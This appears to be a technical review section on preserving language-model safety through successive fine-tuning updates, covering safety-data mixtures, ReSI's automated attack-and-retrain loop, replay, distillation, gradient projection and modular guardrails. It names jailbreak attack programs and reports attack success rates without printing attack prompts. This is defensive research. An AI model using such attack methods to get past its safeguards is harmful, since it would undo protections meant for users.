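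More safety data does not always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into training on school mathematics. A higher share of safety examples generally lowered the attack success rate and raised over-refusal, but the results depended heavily on the safety dataset. A few examples from the Aegis dataset helped a great deal, but adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again. The paper suggests that the model may have overfitted to the narrow set of risks in the data. If so, examples covering a wider range of risks would help more than a larger share of safety data.

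Published recommendations reflect these differences:

- **A tenth of all examples.** *GR-SAP* (2026) uses this safety share when fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task, after its tests found that a small share was enough to preserve safety. The model already refuses harmful requests and only has to keep doing so.
- **Equal numbers of safety and over-refusal examples.** *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 15 combinations and chose 1,200 of each.
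- **One harmless look-alike for each attack.** *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that this recovered much of the helpfulness lost to training on attacks alone, but raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 points.

The last two concern the balance within the safety data, so they do not conflict with the 10% figure. A developer could use equal numbers of harmful and harmless safety examples with almost any share of safety data in the training mix. None of the three measured how much replay protects old categories while a model learns a new one.

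### ReSI: searching for a mixture in each round

If the right proportions change with every update, a developer can search for them each time. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this search for four language models. The system attacks the current model, tries several training recipes on the successful attacks, and keeps the best result that passes a set of tests. It then repeats the process on the new model.

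#### From attacks to a training recipe

Each round begins with three attack programs, DARWIN, JailbreakSkill and MAGIC, which build attacks from the harmful requests in the training part of WildJailbreak, a public dataset. A judge model scores the answer to each attack from 1 to 5, and ReSI keeps only the attacks whose answers score 5, meaning the answer fully carried out the harmful request.

ReSI then runs short trials. It pairs each source of attacks with each of the available training methods, normally using 512 successful attacks from that source. The methods are:

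- **Critic training.** The model learns to criticise its own answers and judge whether they are safe.
- **Paired answers.** The model learns good answers to harmful requests and to harmless requests with a similar form.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model earns a reward for answering harmful requests safely and for fully answering harmless ones.

All the short trials use only new safety data, the mixture (1, 0, 0). ReSI could therefore drop a combination that would work well with replay but poorly without it, before testing it with replay. ReSI can give one promising trial up to 2,048 attacks, then picks up to two combinations for full training on all the attacks the chosen source found.

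GPT-4o helps choose adjustments when a full run falls short. If safety has improved too little, ReSI adds attacks from another source. If the model refuses too many harmless requests, ReSI adds harmless counterparts. If the model follows instructions less well, ReSI sets the share of general examples to 15% or 20%, or halves either the learning rate or the number of training steps. A successful run can continue with reinforcement learning. ReSI allows three revisions after the first attempt at each training stage.

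ReSI therefore has a direct rule for raising the share of general data, but no such rule for raising the replay share when an old defence weakens. Adding general data leaves the ratio of new to replayed safety examples unchanged. Zheng and colleagues allow the replay share to vary between recipes, but they do not explain how the values used in ReSI were chosen.

#### The acceptance gate

A new version has to pass every one of these tests:

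| Test | Prompts | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 128 held-out WildJailbreak requests | Fewer successful attacks than on the last accepted model |
| Harmless requests | 50 from XSTest | At most 3 points below the original model |
| Following instructions | 50 from IFEval | At most 3 points below the original model |

If the current model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak is below 5%, ReSI instead tests for improvement on 50 requests from H-CoT, an attack that manipulates the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In that case, it allows the WildJailbreak rate to rise by up to 2 points. If several versions pass, ReSI keeps the one with the largest safety gain. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

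Comparing helpfulness with the original model is a good choice because it limits the total loss, which guards against a slow decline like the one seen with MART. The WildJailbreak allowance lacks this protection because each round measures the 2 points from the latest model.

The tests are also small. One fewer successful attack out of 128 counts as a safety gain, and on XSTest the gate permits one lost answer out of 50 but not two. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. ReSI picks the best of several versions, so the chosen version's score will tend to be too high.

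There is no separate test for each harm category, so a developer who used this gate when adding new categories would need to set a limit on the forgetting score of each old one.

#### Results on four models

ReSI accepted two rounds each for Qwen3.6-27B and Ministral-3-14B, three for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one for Safin-1. The table gives attack success rates before the first round and after the last. X-Teaming is an automated attack that adapts over a whole conversation, and HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests.

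| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.05% → 0.45% | 3.75% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 80.50% → 16.98% |
| Ministral | 85.15% → 2.60% | 53.50% → 3.00% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.67% |
| DeepSeek | 35.15% → 0.70% | 33.25% → 2.00% | 100% → 0% | 98.74% → 37.74% |
| Safin | 2.10% → 0.35% | 0.25% → 0.25% | 82% → 6% | 64.78% → 43.40% |

The X-Teaming results are the most impressive because ReSI did not use that attack for training or selection. The attack's average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. On the same test, the rates for the four leading commercial and open models in the comparison ranged from 56.69% to 84.85%.

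The models mostly remained helpful. Qwen and DeepSeek answered a slightly larger share of the harmless XSTest prompts than before, while the share fell by 2.8 points for both Ministral and Safin. Instruction-following scores dropped by 1.3 to 2.1 points. Ministral lost more on two other tests, about 5 points on graduate-level science and 3 on general knowledge. The gate tests neither ability, so it could not have detected these losses.

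The attack success rates use a strict definition of success that excludes answers scoring 4, even though those answers contain explicitly prohibited content. The true rate of harmful answers is therefore probably higher. The large improvements are still credible, because the same definition applies before and after training. The small differences are less credible, because Zheng and colleagues compare single runs and warn that the results do not establish statistical significance.

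Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the final H-CoT, XSTest and IFEval tests also overlap with the tests used to choose the models. The final H-CoT test has only 50 requests, as many as the selection test, so all of them may have already influenced the choice. The final WildJailbreak test uses separate requests.

#### How much the chosen recipes replay

The published recipes list the replayed examples, so the shares are easy to calculate. Four of the accepted rounds came after a model's first round, so they had earlier ReSI training to preserve.

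| Round | New safety | Replayed safety | General | Replay share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, second | 4,092, then 1,978 | None listed | None listed | 0% |
| Ministral, second | 604 | 484 | None listed | 44% |
| DeepSeek, second | 6,720 | None listed | 1,680 | 0% |
| DeepSeek, third | 5,040 | 1,680 | 1,680 | 20% |

Qwen's second round consisted of critic training followed by reinforcement learning, and the recipe lists no replay for either stage. The replay share in the other rounds ranged from zero to 44%, and all four models ended with low attack success rates on HarmBench.

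These results don't show that replay is unnecessary, because the recipes also differ in the model, the training method, the learning rate and the source of attacks. Ministral's round used 1,088 examples and a learning rate of 1e-6, while DeepSeek's used 8,400 examples and a rate 50 times higher. No experiment repeats a round with only the replay removed, so we can't isolate its effect.

Qwen's second round suggests that other settings can matter more than the proportions. After the critic training, attacks succeeded on 2.34% of the WildJailbreak selection requests and 26% of those from H-CoT, and the model failed the gate because it followed instructions less well. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning then cut the attack rates to 0% and 4% and restored enough of the model's instruction-following ability for it to pass. After 50 steps, both rates were slightly higher again, at 0.78% and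 8%, and ReSI kept the 20-step version.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about new harm categories. Every round draws its harmful requests from the same WildJailbreak collection, so the later rounds mainly add new forms of attack. As with MART, the model keeps seeing familiar harms, which probably reduces the need for replay. HarmBench comes closer to a test of retained safety because ReSI does not train on it. But Zheng and colleagues report only an overall total for its 400 requests, measured before the first round and after the last, so a loss in one category or a temporary loss between those measurements could go unnoticed.

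### Which old examples to replay

The choice of old examples matters as well as the number. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) compared ways to choose a small safety set for ordinary fine-tuning. Their paper, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, is the peer-reviewed version of *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained a Llama 2 model on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues published.

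The researchers first sorted the pool of examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. This revealed some bad examples in a dataset meant to teach safety. In one, the user asks about the laws on shop robberies in Kentucky, and the answer treats the question as a plan to commit one. A developer who replays old data at random would teach the model such mistakes again.

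Pham and colleagues first tested 50 examples of each kind and found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. They then compared random selection with several more deliberate methods. One of the best used only refusals of harmful requests, with equal numbers from each harm category. A scoring model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and the average was 2.37 with no safety examples.

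| Examples added | Share of all examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, refusals balanced by category | Attack success, random | Attack success, refusals balanced by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
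| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helps most when the developer can replay only a few examples. With 150 examples, the balanced refusals cut the harm score by half, while random selection cut it by 38%. By 500, the two methods' results are within each other's margins of error. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples improves safety little, and over-refusal keeps rising.

Balancing the examples across categories and using only refusals both lowered the harm score. With 150 examples, balancing alone lowered it from 1.48 to 1.32, and also using only refusals lowered it to 1.19. A different method, which chose the refusals most similar to known examples of each category, reached 1.39 with 100 examples. The abstract reports this result as a 41% reduction from 0.05% more data, but adding 100 examples to 20,000 is an increase of 0.5%.

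The main experiment seems to have used the version of Llama 2 without Meta's chat and safety training, so it measures how well the examples teach safety as much as how well they preserve it. A smaller test, on models that already had chat training, is closer to replay. It also found a benefit from balanced refusals, though a smaller one. With 100 examples, Llama 3 Instruct had a harm score of 0.70 with balanced refusals and 0.83 with random choice, while Qwen 2.5 Instruct had scores of 0.97 and 1.09.

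A developer adding a category has a stronger reason to balance the replay set across old categories than to fill it only with refusals. A random sample can miss a small category altogether, and that category may have no other protection in the update. The replay set also needs harmless requests near the old boundaries, even if they lower the harm score less than refusals do.

The developer can also choose examples by difficulty. *GR-SAP* draws half its safety examples from cases that first produced unsafe answers, where enough are available. These cases make up less than 10% of its data, so a random draw would include few of them. Chen and colleagues similarly gave more training to fragile examples. To keep the categories balanced as well, the developer could choose the hardest examples within each one.

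### A worked budget of 10,000 examples

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a developer wants to add exam cheating to the nine harm categories a model already covers, and can train on 10,000 examples. It assigns 2,500 (25%) to exam cheating, 4,500 (45%) to replay of old examples and 3,000 (30%) to general tasks. All the examples have the same loss weight. The developer has 45,000 old examples stored, but some categories have many more than others.

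There are three simple ways to divide the replay budget. Uniform sampling gives each category the same number. Sampling by size takes a tenth of each category's stored examples. The third way gives more to categories whose scores slipped in a short trial run. If F_j is the forgetting score of category j in points, counted as zero if the category did not slip, its number of examples is:

n_j = 4,500 × (1 + F_j/2) / Σ(1 + F_i/2)

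In the trial, performance drops by 4 points on privacy, by 2 on self-harm and not at all on the other seven categories. Privacy then gets a weight of 3, self-harm 2 and each of the others 1, for a total of 12.

| Old category | Stored | Uniform | By size | Extra for slipped categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 12,000 | 500 | 1,200 | 375 |
| Hate speech | 9,000 | 500 | 900 | 375 |
| Fraud | 7,000 | 500 | 700 | 375 |
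| Self-harm | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 750 |
| Sexual content | 4,000 | 500 | 400 | 375 |
| Drugs | 3,000 | 500 | 300 | 375 |
| Weapons | 2,500 | 500 | 250 | 375 |
| Privacy | 1,500 | 500 | 150 | 1,125 |
| Extremism | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 375 |
| **Total** | **45,000** | **4,500** | **4,500** | **4,500** |

Sampling categories in proportion to their size gives violence 12 times as many examples as extremism. That makes sense only if violence needs 12 times as much protection, and the amount of stored data is a poor guide to how much a category needs. A category may be large because its examples were easy to collect, or because an earlier team spent a year on it.

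The gradient condition gives a rough way to compare the three. Suppose the gradient for each old category has a cosine of −0.2 with the gradient for exam cheating, all the gradients have equal length, and the other examples in the mixture neither help nor harm the old categories. Each old category then requires at least 0.2 × 2,500 = 500 examples. Uniform sampling gives all nine just enough. Sampling by size gives five of them too few, including extremism, which gets only a fifth of that minimum.

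If the gradient for privacy is only half as long as the one for exam cheating, privacy needs 1,000 examples, and only the third method provides them. It does so by giving the seven steady categories 375 each, which is enough only if their cosines are no lower than −0.15. Their steady scores in the trial make this plausible, but a short trial may miss a loss that appears later in a full run.

The third method can also respond to noise. With 200 prompts per category, a fall of 2 points is well within the margin of error, so the extra 375 examples for self-harm may be a response to a loss that never happened. A retest on new prompts would usually show this, and setting a minimum number of examples for every category would help keep the extra examples from weakening another category.

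A developer could reasonably start with uniform sampling, run a short trial, and then shift examples only towards categories with a confirmed drop in performance. The developer must also divide each category's examples between harmful requests and harmless ones close to the boundary. An even split is a sensible start, but the best balance depends on which errors the model makes, as SESG's tests on gambling showed.

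## Limiting how far the update changes the model

Choosing the right training examples is one way to protect old categories. Another is to restrict how far the new version can depart from the earlier one. The developer can train it to reproduce the earlier model's outputs, penalise changes to its weights or outputs, remove the damaging part of each training step, or put the new category in a separate module. (SafePatching also restricts the change, but only after training, when it discards most of each patch.)

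Most of these methods preserve the earlier model's mistakes as well as its good behaviour. A developer who adds exam cheating as a harm category wants the model to keep refusing to help with fraud, but not to stay willing to write exam answers.

### Distilling the earlier model

Distillation trains a model to reproduce the output probabilities of another model, called the teacher. In an update, the teacher is the earlier version. The developer runs it on old prompts and answers, and saves its logits, which are the raw scores it gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The new version then reads the same text during training, and the loss increases as its logits z move away from the saved ones:

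L = L_new + α × mean[(z − z_old)²]

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new examples, and α sets the strength of the distillation.

Supervised replay, by contrast, trains on the written answers. If the earlier model refused a fraud request with 90% probability, supervised replay pushes that probability towards 100%, while distillation is meant to keep it at 90%.

This form of distillation, dark experience replay (DER), needs old prompts and a copy of the earlier model. If the original answers are missing, the earlier model can generate new ones. Another form, learning without forgetting (LwF), needs no old data because it compares the two models on the new examples. LwF would suit a company that has only the weights of someone else's model, but it is risky when the earlier model was wrong about the new category.

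Suppose the earlier model refuses 10% of exam-cheating requests, and the developer trains on refusals of those requests while distilling on them too. Treat each response as a single label, and let p be the new model's probability of refusing, t the teacher's, and λ the strength of the distillation. If the distillation compares probabilities, the loss is:

−log p − λ[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

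Suppose the new model is trained to refuse requests in the new category, but is also distilled from the old model on those requests, with weight λ. If the old model refuses them with probability t, the combined loss is lowest when the new model refuses with probability p = (1 + λt)/(1 + λ). With t = 0.1 and λ = 1, the new model learns to refuse only 55% of the time. Reducing λ to 0.1 raises this to 92%, but also weakens the protection of the model's other behaviour. A better solution is to distil only on old categories and ordinary requests, and to train on written answers for the new category.

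### Testing distillation against supervised replay

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested supervised replay and distillation separately and together. They fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. None of these tasks adds a harm category, so the results apply to the update loop only by analogy.

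Each task had 5,000 examples, and the researchers mixed in the same 500 safety examples every time. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. The researchers used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and merged these matrices into the model after each task. The loss was:

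L = L_task + β L_replay + α D

L_replay is the loss on the written safety answers, and D is the mean squared difference between the model's logits and the original model's on the same examples. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training. The table shows the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The attack success rate is measured on 240 HarmBench requests.

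| Model and training | Attack success | Hard harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
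| Supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

On Mistral, supervised replay lowered the attack success rate by 51.1 points from the original, but raised over-refusal on the hard prompts by 53.4 points. Distillation had much smaller effects, lowering attack success by 5.4 points and raising over-refusal by 5.1.

The researchers kept only stored requests that the original model handled correctly, either by refusing a harmful request or by answering a harmless one. Supervised replay still made Mistral refuse far more of all other requests. Distillation prevented the damage from the three tasks, but it also preserved the original models' faults. Mistral still answered about half of all harmful requests, and Llama still refused nearly three-quarters of the hard harmless prompts.

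Combining the two worked well on Llama, where it kept almost all the safety gain from supervised replay and cut over-refusal on XSTest from 24.9% to 10.5%. It helped less on Mistral, which still refused 60.5% of the hard harmless prompts. Changing the stored examples to an even split of harmful and harmless requests lowered this refusal rate by 11 to 15 points in the two task orders tested, but attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

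Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so they did not reveal these side effects. The order of the tasks also mattered. Without replay or distillation, Llama's attack success rate was 10.4% when science questions came first, but averaged 47.7% at the end of sequences in which they came last. A kind of training that does little damage in one update may therefore do much more damage after several other updates.

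The main contrast between supervised replay and distillation also appeared with three random seeds and, in one task order, on a third model, Gemma. But automated judges scored every answer without a human check, and the harmful requests were not adapted to the model.

Examples for a new harm category mostly teach the model to be cautious, so distilling the earlier version's answers to harmless requests might be more useful than distilling its old refusals. This would be a good choice only if the earlier version answered those requests well.

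#### The refusal direction

A developer might try to detect lost safety from the network's internal activity instead of testing thousands of answers. Earlier research found that a single "refusal direction" controls much of a model's refusal behaviour. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the network's average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. The cosine between the directions found before and after training shows how far the direction has turned, with 1 meaning no change.

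Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that how well a model preserves the direction is a poor guide to its safety. On Mistral, the cosine was 0.976 after distillation, 0.737 after training on the tasks alone and 0.718 after supervised replay. The distilled model still answered 46.7% of harmful requests. The direction turned by almost the same amount in the other two models, but the one trained on the tasks alone answered 69.6% and the one trained with replay answered 1.0%.

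The researchers also deleted each model's own refusal direction from its internal activity. On Llama, this removed 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. The supervised model may have used another direction or layer to refuse. The test used only 60 prompts and one layer per model, but the difference is large. A developer can monitor the refusal direction to learn how a model has changed, but still needs the retention matrix to know whether the model is safe.

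### Penalising changes to weights and outputs

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old behaviour:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_i,old)²

F_i measures the importance of weight i. To estimate it, the developer takes the slope of the log-probability of each old answer with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages over the old examples. Suppose the new examples pull on each of two weights with a constant slope of 1, and λ is 1. Each weight moves by 1/F_i, where the penalty balances the pull. A weight with an importance of 4 moves by 0.25, and one with an importance of 0.1 moves by 10.

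EWC needs the old examples only once, to estimate how important each weight is. The developer can then delete them and keep one importance score per weight. But the scores are estimates that hold only near the old weights. Well-learned refusals have small gradients, so the weights behind them may get low scores and little protection, even though a large change to those weights would damage the refusals.

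The penalty does not refer directly to the new category, so it does not hold the model to its old answers on exam cheating. It can still slow the correction if those answers depend on weights that are important for fraud, and it cannot exempt one kind of request.

A penalty on outputs works more like distillation. In reinforcement learning, developers often reduce the reward when the model's answers become much less probable under the earlier version. If refusing earns a reward that is r higher than complying, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best odds of refusal are:

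p/(1 − p) = [p_old/(1 − p_old)] × e^(r/β)

Suppose the earlier model refused 1% of exam-cheating requests and r is 1. With β = 0.1, the new model should refuse 99.6% of them. With β = 0.5, it should refuse only 7%, even though every refusal gets a higher reward than every harmful answer. A value of β that worked for improving an existing category may therefore be much too high for a new one.

### Projecting gradients away from old behaviour

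Instead of adding a penalty to the loss, a developer can change the training step directly. A-GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, computes the gradient on some stored old examples and checks whether the new gradient conflicts with it. If their dot product is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

g̃ = g_new − [(g_new · g_old)/|g_old|²] g_old

In the earlier toy example, the fraud gradient was g_old = (3, 1) and the emotional reliance gradient was g_new = (−2, 2). Their dot product is −4 and |g_old|² is 10, so the corrected gradient is (−2, 2) + 0.4 × (3, 1) = (−0.8, 2.4). Its dot product with the fraud gradient is zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, to a first approximation, the fraud loss stays level instead of rising by 0.04, and the emotional reliance loss falls by 0.064 instead of 0.08.

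Some methods remove the shared part of the update even when it would help. In the exam-cheating example, g_new was (2, −1) and its product with the fraud gradient was 5. A-GEM would leave this step unchanged. Full orthogonal projection would change it to (0.5, −1.5), which halves the progress on exam cheating and loses the improvement on fraud. This could be a serious drawback when adding a harm category, because the model may learn fastest by extending refusals it already has.

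Because projection does not copy the earlier model's answers on the new category, training can correct any that were wrong, but only in directions the projection allows. When the new gradient points exactly opposite to the old one, projection removes all of it and the model learns nothing.

#### Four methods after one new task

Alssum and colleagues compared distillation, weight penalties and projection as ways to preserve old safety behaviour. They trained a Llama 2 model on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned separate copies for mathematics, film reviews and code. DER and A-GEM could use stored safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. The table gives the average attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests.

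| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code | Mathematics, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 76.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | Not reported |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 16.6% |

DER was the most reliable at preventing harmful answers. EWC did badly, leaving the attack success rate at 44.8% after training on mathematics and cutting the share of coding problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. A-GEM worked well except when the task data included harmful answers, which directly conflict with the old refusals.

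The LwF result with harmful data is less reassuring for a developer adding a category. If the figure is correct, 500 examples that taught the model to give harmful answers had almost no effect, because distillation kept its behaviour close to the earlier model's. Distillation could also stop 500 refusals of exam cheating from having an effect. It was less effective with 20% harmful data, when LwF's attack success rate jumped to 55.6%. The published LwF rates for all three tasks are identical with and without 10% harmful data, which could be a copying error.

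In the mathematics run with 10% harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the extra safety data. But they do not give the rate before fine-tuning, and the results on Mistral and Llama suggest that DER may just have preserved existing over-refusal.

#### SafeAnchor: protecting safety through several tasks

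Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combine projection with two other safeguards. Their method protects old safety behaviour while a model learns medicine, law and code in turn. For each new subject, it works as follows:

1. **Find the directions to protect.** SafeAnchor uses 500 safety examples to find the changes to the LoRA matrices that most affect safe answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the measured effect.
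2. **Restrict the training.** It removes those directions from the task gradient, but less strictly in layers that matter less for safety. It also penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the safety examples.
3. **Test and repair.** It tests the model on 200 other harmful prompts. If the refusal rate falls more than 5% below its original value, SafeAnchor trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task data.

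When a Llama 2 chat model was trained with SafeAnchor on three subjects in turn, its safety score fell from 91.4 to 89.8, then 87.1, then 85.2. With ordinary training it fell to 43.6. SafeAnchor scored 61.4 on the subjects themselves, only 1.3 points below ordinary training. Projection accounted for most of the safety benefit, since the output penalty and the repair step together added less than 3 points to the final safety score. After two more subjects, finance and science, the safety score was 81.6, a further loss of about 2 points per update.

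The safety score averages measures of refusal, truthfulness and lack of social bias, and Guo and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. Most runs needed no repair, and every repaired model reportedly passed a threshold of 86.8, yet the average final score is 85.2. These results are hard to reconcile, though the two numbers may come from different tests.

Mixing 10% safety data into each subject gave a final score of only 64.8. This seems to contradict the Mistral result, where supervised replay had a strong effect with a replay share of 9.1%. The two experiments used different safety data and tests, and they may also have weighted each safety example differently, since the replay loss on Mistral counted as much as the task loss in every batch that contained a replayed example.

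SafeAnchor's protected directions would need rethinking for a new harm category, because learning to refuse exam cheating, unlike learning medicine, probably requires changing how the model refuses. A rule like A-GEM's, which restricts an update only when it would worsen performance on earlier tasks, seems a better starting point.

#### Protecting general ability during safety training

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses projection for the opposite purpose, to protect a model's general ability while training it on safety. The method computes one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples of truthful ones, then removes both directions from each safety gradient. It needs only 100 to 200 examples per direction, but has to recompute those two gradients regularly because they change as the model learns.

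After supervised and preference training on 10,000 safety examples, Qwen 2.5's score on following instructions fell from 64.3% to 51.9%. With projection, the model scored 64.0%, and its score on StrongREJECT, a safety test, rose slightly from 95.5% to 97.1%. Projection also restored some of Llama 3.1's ability to follow instructions, but lowered its score on WildChat, another safety test, from 59.4% to 45.8%. Protecting Llama's general ability had made it learn less about safety, which Chaudhry and colleagues call intransigence.

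The paper's headline figure makes the benefit look broader than it is. Sun and colleagues average the relative change on ten tests, and report that projection raised Qwen's average gain from 33.98% to 42.74%. One test of factual knowledge, SimpleQA, accounts for 7.5 of those 8.8 points. The original Qwen scored only 3.33% on it, so a small change in score is a large relative change. After the update, Qwen scored 0.53% without projection and 3.03% with it.

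A developer could adapt the method to protect old harm categories by computing one gradient per category, but the protection would depend heavily on the examples used. In a test with preference training alone, protecting only the helpful direction left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, while protecting the truthful one brought it to 3.17%. Similarly, a direction computed from fraud examples might do little to protect the self-harm category.

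#### Projecting the finished update

Safe LoRA applies projection after training instead of at every step. It compares the chat model's weights with those of its predecessor, which had no safety training, treats the difference as the safe direction of change, and projects parts of the new update onto it. In tests by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, this lowered Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on hard prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%. With the same setting, Mistral's attack success rate was slightly higher than without projection. A much stricter setting, tested in one task order, lowered it to 50.4%, close to the original model's 52.1%. The method needs no old examples, but it depends on the chat model's original safety training being good.

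### Separate modules for new categories

All the methods so far let new training change the weights that handle old categories. A developer can avoid this by freezing the old parts and training a new module for the new category. The new module does not inherit the earlier model's mistakes about that category, since it can learn from corrected labels. The clearest examples are guardrail models. Separate modules are harder to combine in a chatbot, because the user needs a single coherent answer.

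#### RouteGuard's frozen experts

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, which divides 15 harm categories among five small "expert" models. The experts cover AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router reads each conversation and chooses which experts should examine it, or none if it seems harmless. Each chosen expert lists any violations it finds, and RouteGuard reports all of them.

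To add a new area of harm, the developer trains a new expert and leaves the others frozen. The router also has to learn when to use the new expert. Mo and colleagues retrain it on 20% of the data from every area, old and new, so the system still needs old examples.

In the RouteGuard paper's expansion test, the five areas were added one at a time. For comparison, single guardrail models of three sizes were trained on each new area in turn. The paper's chart shows that the single models got worse at identifying categories after these updates, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance. The text gives no exact scores for this test.

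The comparison also favours RouteGuard, because its router trained on 20% of the old data and the single models trained on none. Ung and colleagues nearly restored a forgotten safety task with 5% of its original data, so a single model trained on the same 20% as the router might have done much better. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the frozen experts and how much from replay.

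#### How frozen parts can still regress

Freezing an expert ensures that it gives the same output for the same input, apart from any randomness, but the router may still send that input to a different expert. If the router sends a fraction r of fraud cases to the fraud expert, and the expert catches a fraction e of those, this route catches r × e of all fraud cases. Suppose e stays at 95%, but adding a new expert lowers r from 98% to 90%. The share of fraud cases caught this way then falls from 93.1% to 85.5%.

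RouteGuard's tests show that good experts can give bad results when the router chooses badly. With the same five experts, the average F1 score across categories was 71.0 with the largest router, 67.8 with the smallest, and only 48.6 with a simple router that copied the choices made for similar past examples. These tests compared different routers, however, not one router before and after an update.

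A developer could remove the router and run every expert on every request. If the old experts stay frozen and the system blocks whatever any expert flags, adding an expert can never cause it to miss harm that it caught before. But a new expert can only add false alarms, so the system can become less helpful on harmless requests. If six experts each wrongly flag a different 1% of harmless requests, the system blocks 6% of them, compared with 5% before the sixth expert was added.

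#### R²-Guard's combining rules

Other systems combine the modules' scores by calculation. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses separate models to estimate the probability that a request belongs to each harm category, and also estimates the probability that it is unsafe overall. Logical rules then connect the categories. A direct rule might be "self-harm implies unsafe", and an indirect one "self-harm instructions imply self-harm". Each rule has a weight w that sets its importance.

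R²-Guard considers every possible combination of labels. It multiplies the estimated probabilities of the labels in a combination, then multiplies the result by e^w for each rule that the combination obeys. The final probability that a request is unsafe is the total for all combinations labelled unsafe, divided by the total for all combinations. With direct rules alone, this simplifies to:

P(unsafe) = q / [q + (1 − q) k₁k₂…]

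where k_i = 1 − p_i(1 − e^(−w_i)). Here q is the initial estimate that the request is unsafe, and p_i is the estimated probability of category i.

In R²-Guard, a developer adds a category by supplying a model and rules for it, without retraining the other category models. Kang and Li report that R²-Guard adapts effectively to unseen categories this way. The method can still fail, as the formula shows.

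Suppose a student asks for an explanation of last year's exam. The initial estimate is q = 0.3, the fraud model gives 0.2, and every rule has a weight of 3. The final probability is 35%, so a system with a 50% threshold allows the request. The developer then adds an exam-cheating model that mistakenly gives this request a probability of 0.6. The final probability rises to 55%, so the system now blocks this harmless request.

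The developer might respond by raising the threshold to 60%. A real fraud request that scores 56% would then get through, even though the fraud model, its rule and its score have not changed.

An indirect rule can weaken an old category more directly. Suppose the developer adds a broad category called deception and the rule "fraud implies deception", again with a weight of 3. The frozen fraud model correctly gives a fraudulent request a probability of 80%, but the new deception model misses it and gives 10%. With only these two categories and the rule, the probability of fraud falls to 37%, because the rule makes fraud without deception unlikely.

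To find such failures, the developer has to test the complete system on the old prompts after every addition. Recording the router's choice, each module's score and the final decision for every prompt would show which part caused a regression.

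## Removing successive harmful concepts from image generators

Developers of image generators also have to block new kinds of harmful content as they discover them. A common approach, concept erasure, changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen subject or style. Researchers have tested sequences of up to 100 removals, far more than the three harm categories that Zhao and colleagues added to a language model. But these long sequences remove celebrities, artistic styles and objects, so they are better evidence about the effects of repeated edits than about removing harmful content.

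### How erasure changes an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over many steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the current image and removes some of it. The prompt guides these estimates. A text encoder turns its words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and two matrices in the network turn each embedding E into a "key" and a "value":

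k = W_K E and v = W_V E

The keys determine which words affect which parts of the image, and the values determine what those words contribute.

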